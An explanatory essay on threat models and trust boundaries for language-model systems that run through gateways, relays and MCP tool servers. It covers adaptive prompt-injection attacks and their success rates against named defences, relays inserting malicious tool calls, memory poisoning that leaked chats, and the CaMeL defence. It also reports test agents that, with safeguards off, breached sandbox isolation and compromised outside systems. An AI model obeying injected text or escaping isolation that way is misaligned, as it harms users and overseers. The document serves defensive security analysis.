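# Threat models and trust boundaries for AI systems that run through intermediaries

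## How a request reaches a model, and who handles it on the way

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Few users of the strongest models run them on their own machines. A company called the provider runs the model in a data centre, and other software sends it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which fixes the format of requests and answers. The simplest arrangement has two parties, the customer's application and the provider, but many have more. An employer may route its staff's requests through one server, a reseller may forward requests under its own account, and separate servers may supply the model with tools and data. An intermediary is any component along the way that can read, change, redirect or record what passes through it.

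Whether such a system is secure depends on which of these parties we assume to be honest and whom we want protection from. A threat model records those assumptions, and a trust boundary is a line between parts of the system that we trust to different degrees. The running example is the coding-agent path, in which a developer's coding agent sends its requests through a company gateway and then a relay to the provider.

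### One request, hop by hop

A coding agent is a program that uses a model to do software work inside a project. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and passes the results back to the model, whose reply determines the next step. When a developer types "fix the failing build", an example from *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the request that leaves the developer's machine is much longer. It contains the agent's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the source files the agent has already opened, a list of the tools the model may use, and the name of the model that should answer.

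The agent sends all this to the gateway, an intermediary that the company runs for its own traffic to models. To redirect Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to a gateway, the developer or an administrator only has to set one address and one credential, according to Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* distinguishes two kinds of credential. Each developer holds a key issued by the gateway, which identifies that developer and doesn't work at the provider. The gateway holds the company's own key for the upstream service and uses it for all forwarded traffic. Anthropic's diagram shows a provider upstream, but on the coding-agent path the upstream is a relay, which issued the company's key. The developer may never learn this, since Claude Code can't detect which upstream a gateway forwards to, according to Anthropic's guidance for gateway operators.

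A relay is an intermediary run by a third party that resells or forwards access to models. Several papers call it a router, but it is different from the device that moves packets around a network. Xie and colleagues describe how the relay authenticates the caller, picks an upstream account from a pool it manages, attaches that account's provider key, forwards the request, streams the answer back and records how many tokens were used. Tokens are the word fragments that providers use to measure text and charge for it. The provider therefore receives a request from the relay's account, and the key doesn't identify the company or developer behind it.

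Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that a request can pass through several relays in a row, and that the client configures only the first.

The provider runs the model, and the answer travels back along the same hops. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the answer into two parts, written *r* = ⟨*r*^txt, *r*^act⟩. The first is the explanation that the developer reads. The second is the tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and its arguments. In Xie and colleagues' example, it is a command to install lodash, a common JavaScript library. The tool call arrives as text and becomes an action only when the agent carries it out, which a coding agent does on the developer's machine with the developer's authority. Agents can ask for approval first, but Fu and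 colleagues report that most users let them proceed without it.

The command's output then goes into the next request, which passes through the gateway and the relay to the provider, and the model answers again. A single task can take many round trips.

### The branch to the tool server

The agent on this path also connects to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications reach external tools and data. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains the parts using the example of a travel assistant. The user's application passes what the user wants to the model, which formulates a structured request. A client library inside the application translates that request into a protocol message. An MCP server then matches the message to one of its tools, runs the tool and returns the result.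 The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of the current version gives a very small example, in which a client asks a server to run a tool named "search" with the query "otters".

In the developer's case, the tool might search the company's bug tracker. The agent's call to the MCP server bypasses the gateway that carries model traffic. A company can put a second gateway on this path, and the 2026 version of the protocol places tool names in message headers so that such a gateway can route and authorise calls without opening the body. To use a bug report, however, the agent has to include it in its next request to the model, where the model gateway, the relay and the provider can all read it. The report's text can also influence what the model does next. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text that a model reads gets it to follow someone other than its user or operator.

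The NSA notes that authentication is optional in MCP and that many implementations leave it out. The specification gives basic guidance on logging and leaves the rest to whoever builds the server, so many servers log nothing or only minimal operational data.

The table sets out who has what on the coding-agent path.

| Party | Key it presents to the next hop | Content it can read | Records | Bill |
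|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | The developer's gateway key | The whole conversation, local files, tool results | Session history on the developer's machine | Pays nothing directly |
| Company gateway | The company's relay key | Every request and answer | Whatever audit log the company sets up | Divides the cost among teams |
| Relay | A provider key from the relay's pool | Every request and answer | Its own logs, under its own policy | Charges the company |
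| Provider | None | The request as the relay sent it | Its own logs, under the relay's account | Charges the relay |
| MCP server | Its own keys for the services behind it | Tool names, arguments and results | Often very little | Varies |

### Logs and bills

Each party keeps its own records, which may cover different events. A company can log every model request at its gateway, but that log won't show everything the agent did. Claude Code sends version checks and some safety checks to Anthropic without going through the gateway. A command that runs on the developer's machine appears in the gateway's log only if a later request includes its output.

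Relays differ in what they store. OpenRouter, one of the largest, stores metadata for every request, such as token counts and response times. It stores prompts and answers only if the customer opts in, with a few stated exceptions. These include material it flags as possible child sexual abuse imagery and traffic to certain endpoints where it or the provider may retain content to prevent abuse. Customers cannot have the activity logs deleted, according to OpenRouter's help pages. Each provider behind the relay has its own retention policy. So the only record of what the model actually produced, if one exists, is held by a company that has no contract with the developer and can identify the traffic only as coming from the relay.

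The provider bills the owner of the credential it receives, which on this path is the relay. The relay then bills the company, based on token counts that the relay itself reports. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What the Middleman Delivers* that neither the model name in an answer nor the invoice can confirm what the customer received, because the relay controls both.

### Where encryption ends and restarts

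Every connection on the path uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS encrypts data between two endpoints so that nobody on the network between them can read it or alter it undetected. It also lets the client use a certificate to check that it has reached the intended server.

TLS encrypts a request only between the endpoints of each connection, and the coding-agent path has three connections rather than one from developer to provider. They run from agent to gateway, gateway to relay, and relay to provider. The gateway terminates TLS, which means it ends the encrypted connection from the agent and decrypts the request. It processes the request as plaintext (ordinary readable text), then encrypts it again with different keys for the relay. The relay does the same before sending the request to the provider. An eavesdropper on the office Wi-Fi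 or an internet carrier between the relay and the provider can't read the request, but the gateway and the relay can read all of it, including source code, tool calls and any password in a file the agent has read.

The gateway can read the request without anyone breaking the encryption or forging a certificate. The agent is configured to connect to the gateway, and the gateway proves its identity, so TLS works as designed. By contrast, a network router forwards encrypted packets without the keys to open them, and the servers of an end-to-end encrypted messaging service carry messages that only the sender and recipient can read.

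An intermediary that converts requests from one provider's format to another's, or screens them for forbidden content, has to work on the content. But its operator does not need to see the content to choose an account or count tokens for a bill. Xie and colleagues built a relay whose operator does both without seeing any prompt or answer. Most relays are not built this way, so for now operators' full access to plaintext comes more from how people build relays than from what the job requires.

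Hop-by-hop encryption also gives the developer no way to check that the answer arrived unaltered. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, so the agent has no provider signature to check when an answer arrives. The study caught nine of 428 relays exploiting this gap by inserting malicious code into tool calls.

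Anthropic's API has one check that can detect altered content, but it applies to requests rather than answers. The API ties the model's recorded reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and rejects a later request if the instructions, tools or earlier messages have changed. This can expose an intermediary that rewrites requests inconsistently. An intermediary that makes the same change every time would presumably pass, because the provider would see a consistent conversation. When the API rejects a request, Claude Code drops the old reasoning and retries, so the session continues. The developer still can't check whether the answer they received matches what the provider sent.

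### Other intermediaries, and why people use them

Intermediaries sit between applications and models for mostly good reasons.

A gateway keeps the provider key off hundreds of laptops, and when an employee leaves, the company only has to revoke one gateway key. Anthropic lists other benefits: usage figures by team, budgets, an audit log for compliance, and the ability to change providers in one place. Fu and colleagues count more than 240 million Docker Hub downloads of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source gateway. A gateway can also connect an agent to another company's models. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* explains how to use Anthropic's agent with Google's or OpenAI's models, an arrangement that Anthropic does not support.

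People use relays for lower prices, easier payment and access from countries that the providers do not serve. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists China, Russia and Iran as places where customers cannot reach OpenAI's API directly. The paper distinguishes ordinary resale from "shadow APIs", which get around regional limits, sell access on their own credentials and do not document where requests go. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs identified in the paper. OpenRouter is not a shadow API because it discloses its routing, and it attracts users by offering more than 400 models from over 60 providers through one account. A relay can also protect privacy by deliberately hiding who sent a request, although the same loss of identity causes problems for an investigator on the coding-agent path. DuckDuckGo, the search company, removes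 personal metadata such as internet addresses from chats before forwarding them, so providers see requests from DuckDuckGo and not from individual users.

Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform offer models that other companies developed. A business that already has a contract, access controls and approved data locations with one of them can add a model without taking on a new supplier. When the platform serves the model itself, it is the last provider to receive the request, and the model's developer may not handle the request.

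Tool servers, including MCP servers, give a model information and abilities that its training cannot, such as today's bug reports or the power to book a flight. Filters check for company secrets in outgoing traffic and for unlawful or harmful content in both directions. OpenRouter screens requests for child sexual abuse material, even when customers have asked for no data retention. A filter that only reads and blocks causes fewer problems than one that edits, and Anthropic advises gateway operators to inspect requests without modifying them, because rewritten requests break features of the agent.

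Two other kinds of intermediary are easy to forget because they don't handle calls to the model's API. A browser extension that translates pages or corrects grammar can read and change a conversation on a chat website, because it works inside the browser, where TLS doesn't protect the text. A package proxy is a company server that keeps copies of open-source libraries, so that installations run faster and the company can block versions it distrusts. When the developer's agent runs the command to install lodash, the proxy controls which file arrives, so it can determine what the tool call does without having access to the prompt.

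### What the developer has in hand

Suppose some days later a colleague finds a library in the project that nobody remembers choosing. The agent's session history contains the command that installed it, and the gateway's log contains the same command as it arrived from the relay. If the company trusts its own gateway, the matching records make it unlikely that the command changed between the gateway and the developer's machine. They don't show what happened before it reached the gateway. The relay may have altered the tool call, the model may have chosen the library by itself, or a bug report from the MCP server may have steered the model to it. The relay's stored metadata may be only a token count and a time, and the provider may have deleted its copy or may decline to search another customer's account. Wu and colleagues point out that when a path has several intermediaries, a response can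 reveal a problem without showing which of them caused it.

It is also not obvious which changes the company should object to. Wu and colleagues count it as normal operation when a relay converts formats, returns stored answers to repeated questions or switches to a fallback model that the customer has accepted. Quietly adding an instruction to each request is technically very similar, so it is unclear what would count as a compromise and what the developer could show as proof.

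## What a threat model claims

The developer with the unexplained library can't settle whether the path was secure without first choosing a threat model. A security claim then has the form of a conditional:

*If the attacker has no powers beyond C, and the assumptions S hold, then the goal G holds.*

C lists what the attacker can do, such as reading traffic on the office network or operating a relay. S covers everything else the claim relies on, for instance that the gateway runs the software its administrators installed. G is the security goal. On the coding-agent path, one such claim is that if the attacker can read and alter traffic between the servers but can't get into any of them (C), and the gateway, relay and provider are honest and TLS works (S), then the agent receives the tool call the provider sent (G).

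Adding a power to C strengthens the claim, because it then covers more attackers, while adding an assumption to S weakens it. The claim does not cover cases where S is false or the attacker has a power outside C, so it can be true of a system that attackers regularly break into. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) set out their threat model in full in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* because they think disputes about whether a defence works are often disputes about the threat model.

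### The saboteur of 1983

*On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) gave claims of this form an exact mathematical meaning. Every user X has a public encryption function E_X, which anyone can apply, and a private decryption function D_X, which only X can apply. The paper assumes that the encryption is unbreakable and that nobody can tamper with the directory of public functions. The attacker, called the saboteur, can obtain any message on the network, start a conversation with any user, and be the receiver in conversations that others start. The goal is to keep the saboteur from learning the message M that one user sends another.

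In Dolev and Yao's first example, A sends E_B(M) to B with both names in readable form, and B confirms by returning E_A(M). Someone who only listens can't learn M. But a saboteur Z who can also send messages can intercept A's message and forward it to B under Z's own name. B follows the protocol and replies with E_Z(M), which Z decrypts. So the protocol is secure if C contains only listening, but insecure if C also contains sending. Encrypting the sender's name along with the message fixes this, and Dolev and Yao prove that the repaired protocol withstands anything the saboteur can do. A proof is better than intuition here, because adding a second layer of encryption to the repaired protocol makes it breakable again.

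For protocols that only encrypt and decrypt, Dolev and Yao call a protocol insecure if some sequence of operations γ undoes everything that the users did to the original message M. Formally, γN = λ, where N is the sequence of operations that produced some message on the network and λ is the empty sequence. The saboteur can build γ from encryption with any public function, decryption with the saboteur's own private function, and any protocol step that an honest user might perform on request. A security proof shows that no such γ exists, so it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of yet. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *The Dolev-Yao model* describes this saboteur as the basic intruder in virtually all later work on protocols.

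The definition also assumes that the saboteur is not one of the two users exchanging M. On the coding-agent path, the relay is one of those users, so a proof that TLS defeats the saboteur would not establish what the relay does with the plaintext.

### Products judged against their own assumptions

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating IT products, applies the conditional form to whole products. The vendor usually writes a security target, and evaluators judge the product against it. This document defines the security problem as a set of threats, policies and assumptions. A threat is an adverse action by an agent on an asset, such as a hacker copying confidential files from a company network. An assumption is about the product's operating environment, for example that users will not write down their passwords.

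Evaluators take these assumptions as true, and under the standard "they are not tested in any way". The standard also treats the problem definition as "axiomatic", so it doesn't cover how the vendor arrived at that definition. A vendor can make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, and an evaluation can reveal that an assumption is unrealistic. But if a third party's component can't be evaluated because the evidence is unavailable, it becomes part of the surroundings, with the stated objective that it works as intended. A company that had its gateway evaluated this way could treat the relay as part of the surroundings. The certificate would then mean that if the gateway meets its requirements and the relay works as intended, there is assurance that the gateway counters the listed threats.

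### One log entry, three attackers

Suppose the company had asked the relay to store content as well as metadata. The relay's log would then contain an entry with a time, a model name and the command that installed the mystery library, recorded as received from the provider. The company would want to know whether the provider sent that command.

Let E be the entry and H be the hypothesis that the provider sent the command. The strength of the evidence is the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not H), the probability of the entry if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. A ratio far above one supports H, and a ratio of one means the entry doesn't help decide whether H is true.

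If the only attacker is an eavesdropper outside all the servers, nobody can deliberately write a false entry, but a bug could still produce one. If that happens once in 10,000 cases, the ratio is about 10,000. The entry can't show that the relay is honest, though, because this threat model already assumes it is.

A dishonest relay that had inserted the command would write the same entry, so the ratio falls to about one. The gateway's matching record can't raise the ratio. An entry showing that the provider had sent a *different* command would still be informative, because a relay hiding its own tampering has no reason to write such an entry.

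If the relay is honest and the provider is dishonest, the entry is again good evidence of what the provider sent, and the company could use it in a complaint. But the relay copied the model name from the provider's answer, so the entry can't show that the named model, or any model, wrote the command.

| Threat model | Who could have falsified the entry | Did the provider send the command? | Did the named model write it? |
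|---|---|---|---|
| Outside eavesdropper | Nobody | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
| Dishonest relay | The relay | Worthless | Worthless |
| Dishonest provider | The provider, but only in what it supplied | Strong evidence | Worthless |

Nothing in the entry tells the company which row applies. To do better, it needs a record that the relay could not have forged.

Ordinary security software has the same problem. Companies use HashiCorp's Vault to store passwords and keys. Vault's *Security model* promises that, with audit logging switched on, Vault logs requests and responses before a client receives any secret. But it also excludes attackers who can run code on the machine that hosts Vault, so an investigator who suspects such an attacker can't rely on the log as much as they otherwise could.

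### What a test proves depends on who attacks

Dolev and Yao could reason about every attack because their protocols have exact rules. Nobody has comparable rules for how a language model responds to text, so developers mostly test defences against prompt injection by attacking them. A test result supports the conditional only for attackers about as strong as the ones in the test. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure but cannot show that it is secure.

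Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. An adaptive attacker observes how the defended system responds and revises the attack, whereas a fixed attack reuses text written in advance. In their main automated method, one language model proposes injections, another scores the results, and the most promising attempts guide the next round, for up to 800 queries per scenario. They also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, tried a gradient-based method on one defence, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. They assumed ample computing power throughout because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

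They tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with tools while an attacker plants instructions in the tools' results. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. All eight used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model except MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | User tasks completed |
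|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
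| MELON | Reruns the model without the user's request and compares tool calls | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | Model trained on example attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |

The other four defences did no better on other benchmarks. The adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method. They also succeeded every time against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, and Data Sentinel, which checks whether the model can still repeat a secret key. PIGuard resisted attacks better than any other defence in the table, but an agent using it completed about half as many tasks as one without it.

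The results for a second model, GPT-5 Mini, are perhaps stronger evidence against fixed tests. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, even with no defence, so any defence would have earned a perfect score. Adaptive attacks on the undefended model succeeded 75% of the time. On 29 scenarios attempted by both human participants and the automated search, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. However, this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search.

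What the attacker knows also belongs in C. MELON relies on a hidden second prompt, and on one model the search beat it in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with full knowledge of the design. The number of attempts also matters. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in which attacks on coding agents succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

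Later work has found the same pattern, with gaps of varying size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on one small model. Averaged across the defences, the best fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used teams of cooperating agents as the attacker and switched off any protection outside the target model. With 150 queries per scenario, Gemini 4 Argon resisted attackers running on three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios. It resisted an attacker running on Gemini 4 Argon itself in 87% of scenarios, and in 66% when that attacker could use its full budget of up to 320 queries. Quoting any one of these figures as the model's resistance to prompt injection without naming the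 attacker would be a mistake.

Defences that don't depend on the model's judgement have held up better, but the evidence for them is thinner. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed the plan. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules outside the model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handmade adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one such attack, on one weak model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary application code leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

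Some researchers now state the limit as part of the claim. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a new defence, claims robustness only to fixed attacks. Its adaptive attacker mostly got no signal to learn from, so the paper does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness.

### Failures outside the declared model

If someone defeats a product in a way that the vendor's declared threat model had excluded, the vendor may decline to fix the flaw, arguing that nothing it claimed was false.

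1. The vendor claimed only that if the attacker has no powers beyond C, and S holds, then G holds.
2. A case refutes a conditional only if the condition is true in that case and the conclusion is false.
3. Here G failed, but the attack needed a power outside C, or an assumption in S was false.
4. So the condition was false in this case.
5. So the case does not refute the claim.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 1 fails if the vendor advertised the product simply as secure, because that claim is unconditional. Premise 3 requires that the attack *needed* the excluded power. If a dishonest relay steals a password by a method that any outside eavesdropper could have used, the theft also refutes a claim about eavesdroppers. In the experiments above, the argument defends the claim that MetaSecAlign resists AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but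 not the broader claim that it resists prompt injection.

A vendor can make any claim safe by putting enough into S. For example, "If nobody attacks it, the system is secure" is true of every system. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course text, describes a similar real case. Microsoft sponsored a Common Criteria evaluation of Windows 2000 and obtained level 4 of 7. The evaluators used a 1999 set of requirements that assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and covers only inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. According to Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security*, Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista Enterprise were certified under the same requirements. People connected these systems to the internet, where the assumption was false. Gruss observes in *Every Threat Model is Wrong* that an adversary can "just step outside the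 threat model" and attack in some other way.

A threat model's conditional claim may be true and still be useless to the people relying on it, so I think we should judge whether the model fits its use as well as whether it is true. This means asking whether its assumptions hold where people use the product, whether users knew about those assumptions, and who bears the loss if they don't hold.

The assumption that relays are honest failed for about 2% of the relays that Liu and colleagues tested, and the agent can't check whether it holds for its own relay. If the assumption is false, the company loses source code and passwords, while the relay may lose a customer. The developer may not even know that there is a relay. A threat model that assumes honest relays is weak in all these respects, even if every claim derived from it is true.

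If a threat model is judged by its fitness, a failure outside the model also has some consequences. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should evolve as counterexamples appear, and a vendor can do this by widening C or warning users that it won't. An exclusion that the vendor publishes only after the failure can't count as notice. People can still disagree about whether a model is fit, because there is no formula for how often an assumption may fail before the model is unfit.

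### HashiCorp's exclusions

HashiCorp also offers an MCP server that lets an AI agent operate Vault. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* names five threats: hallucination, prompt injection, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, tools that change after approval, and malicious servers that override another server's tools. It excludes only the "foundational model", meaning concerns about the underlying AI models, their training data and their "inherent vulnerabilities".

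HashiCorp has publicly told its users that its threat model excludes these weaknesses, but they are common in practice. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the strongest attacker, at full budget, succeeded in at least a third of scenarios against every model. The customer whose secrets are in Vault would bear the loss. HashiCorp advises customers to give the agent a token with few permissions and to switch off the tools that create, edit or remove secrets. Both measures limit the damage even when the model follows an injected instruction.

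The list for Vault itself is more informative because HashiCorp explains, for most of its seven exclusions, what an attacker with the excluded power could achieve. Someone who steals a client's credentials, for example, gets that client's level of access. The MCP server's exclusion has no such explanation, and its scope is unclear. HashiCorp attributes prompt injection to poor validation of user input, which a server can try to fix. But if the model reads a poisoned bug report and then sends the server a well-formed, authorised request to delete a secret, the server has received no invalid input. As worded, this could be either the prompt injection that HashiCorp lists as a threat or the inherent vulnerability that it excludes.

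## Where a trust boundary lies, and why language models blur it

HashiCorp's wording is hard to apply because the poisoned bug report starts as a stranger's text and reaches Vault as an authorised request to delete a secret. Somewhere along the way it crosses a trust boundary that no part of the system enforces.

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees or controlled by different parties. In a claim with attacker powers C, assumptions S and goal G, a component is "trusted" if its misbehaviour could make G fail, so S must include the assumption that it behaves correctly. The position of the boundary therefore depends on the claim. If the company only wants protection from eavesdroppers, it can assume the relay is honest, which puts the relay on the trusted side. If it wants tool calls to arrive unaltered even when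 the relay is dishonest, the boundary runs between the gateway and the relay.

Engineers usually mark these boundaries on a diagram of the system, where they are easy to confuse with other lines. An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can interact with a system. Closing the bug tracker's public form shrinks the attack surface without changing how far the company trusts strangers. A network perimeter separates the company's machines from the internet. The tracker may run inside the perimeter, but strangers wrote the reports it holds. A privilege level determines what a component may do. A downloaded library's installation script can run with the same privileges as the agent that started it, although different people control the two. A contractual boundary determines who owes what to whom. The relay's contract may entitle the company to compensation for tampering, but the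 relay can still tamper.

### Trusted and trustworthy

A component is trusted if it can break the security claim, and trustworthy if it is unlikely to. Anyone who sends source code through a shadow API trusts its unidentified operator in this sense, even if they have little reason to. The internet carrier between the gateway and the relay may be honest, but nobody has to trust it to keep the request secret, because TLS encrypts the request.

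The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. If the claim is that the agent runs the tool call the provider sent, the base includes the agent, the developer's operating system, the gateway, the relay and the encryption software at each hop. If a base has 20 components, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. With five components, it is about 5%. A small base is also easier to inspect. If the provider signed its answers and the agent checked the signatures, a short piece of signature-checking code would replace the gateway and the relay in the base for this claim.

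*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists what belongs in an AI agent's trusted computing base: the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the security policy, and the reference monitor, a program that permits or rejects each action. The paper also describes an incident that shows how easily people overlook a component. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, agents in separate sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. The agents used it to communicate and get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the package service could break the isolation, it was part of the trusted computing base whether or not anyone had listed it.

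Some designs also put language models in the base. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, relies on two classifiers built from language models, one to screen what the agent reads and one to approve what it does. The paper acknowledges that how well these classifiers resist attack in this role is still unknown, and that the base as a whole is large.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

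*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

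The company kept its billing records in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler could write there, then let it overwrite the billing records.

Every component followed its rules. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Making the compiler reject certain file names would have blocked legitimate uses, and someone would have had to add every new sensitive file to the list. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A user with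 no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A coding agent is a deputy of the same kind, because it acts with the developer's authority on text that other people wrote. For example, the developer might ask it to fix the bug described in a report, and a stranger might have added a request to that report to delete a secret.

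1. The agent's software fetches the report and includes it in the next request to the model, along with the developer's instructions.
2. It turns all of this into one sequence of tokens. Markers show where the report begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from training what they usually mean.
3. The model computes its next tokens from the whole sequence, so any part of the report can influence any part of the answer.
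4. The answer is a tool call that deletes the secret. It contains a tool name and arguments, with no record of whose words led to it.
5. The agent sends the call with the developer's credentials. Vault finds that these credentials permit the deletion, and carries it out.

Step 5 has the same flaw as the operating system at Tymshare. But the compiler was easier to repair, because one part of its code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model has no such separate parts. Giving it capabilities wouldn't be enough, because it would still select among them based on the same mixed text.

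David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns against comparing the two attacks, as many security professionals do. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the user's text only as data. Language models have no equivalent, because internally they only predict the next token and don't distinguish instructions from data. David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

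Nothing in next-token prediction guarantees the separation, but we can't infer from that how often a model will get it wrong. The better models, such as Gemini 4 Argon in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, have learned to tell the two apart much of the time.

David C advises developers to plan for an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary code. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. David C also cites a rule, from a social media discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. After reading a stranger's bug report, the coding agent could do only what the stranger could, which would prevent it from deleting the secret but also from editing the company's code.

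### Quoted text, summaries, memories and the model

If the company runs its own bug-tracker server and the server works perfectly, the company can trust it to return the reports accurately, but strangers wrote the text. The trust boundary therefore runs inside the tool's result. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a defence for agents that operate computer interfaces, places the boundary inside a shopping page, trusting the shop's own buttons and field labels but not customer reviews or third-party adverts. This works only if the software knows who wrote each part. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids the need to know this by treating all tool outputs, and all messages from other agents, as data that can never authorise an action.

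A summary is easier to mistake for trusted text. If a second agent reads fifty bug reports and sends the coding agent a digest, any sentence in the digest may carry a stranger's request, even though a company system wrote it. The digest therefore belongs on the untrusted side with the reports. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the term "boundary laundering" for cases where another agent receives untrusted data as a trusted instruction.

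Stored memory can carry the same problem into later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or website planted instructions in the app's memory feature. From then on, the app sent all the user's conversations to an attacker's server. A memory store can hold both the user's preferences and text from outside, so each entry needs a label recording where it came from. Without one, an investigator who examines only the conversation that leaked won't find the text that caused the leak.

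Published threat models differ on whether to trust the language model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as untrusted. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as trusted and puts the boundary between the agent and the data it reads. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in the trusted computing base, but also calls the model an "untrusted code generator".

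Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate the assumption that nobody has tampered with the model from the assumption that it makes the right decision when it reads hostile text. *Secure-CUA* makes the first assumption and explicitly does not make the second. If an agent carries out every tool call unchecked, its security depends on both, and the model is in the trusted computing base regardless of how the threat model classifies it. Removing the model's decisions from that base requires something else to check them.

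### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), published in 2025, does this with two models and an ordinary program. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

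A privileged model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. An interpreter runs the program. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address, but it can't call any tools. Because the privileged model never reads the email, nothing in the email can add a step to the program, a property researchers call control-flow integrity.

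The email can still corrupt a value. An attacker might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, a weakness in the two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. CaMeL addresses this with information-flow control, which labels data by origin, carries the labels through the program's computation, and checks them before the data reaches a sensitive tool. CaMeL's labels, called capabilities, also record who may read each value.

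Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of CaMeL, give an exact rule for origins. They order the labels as

trusted < user < untrusted < quarantined model's output,

and a value computed from *x* and *y* gets the higher of their two labels:

label(*f*(*x*, *y*)) = max(label(*x*), label(*y*)).

Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so it has the highest label. In CaMeL, a policy can then block the reminder or ask the user to approve the address.

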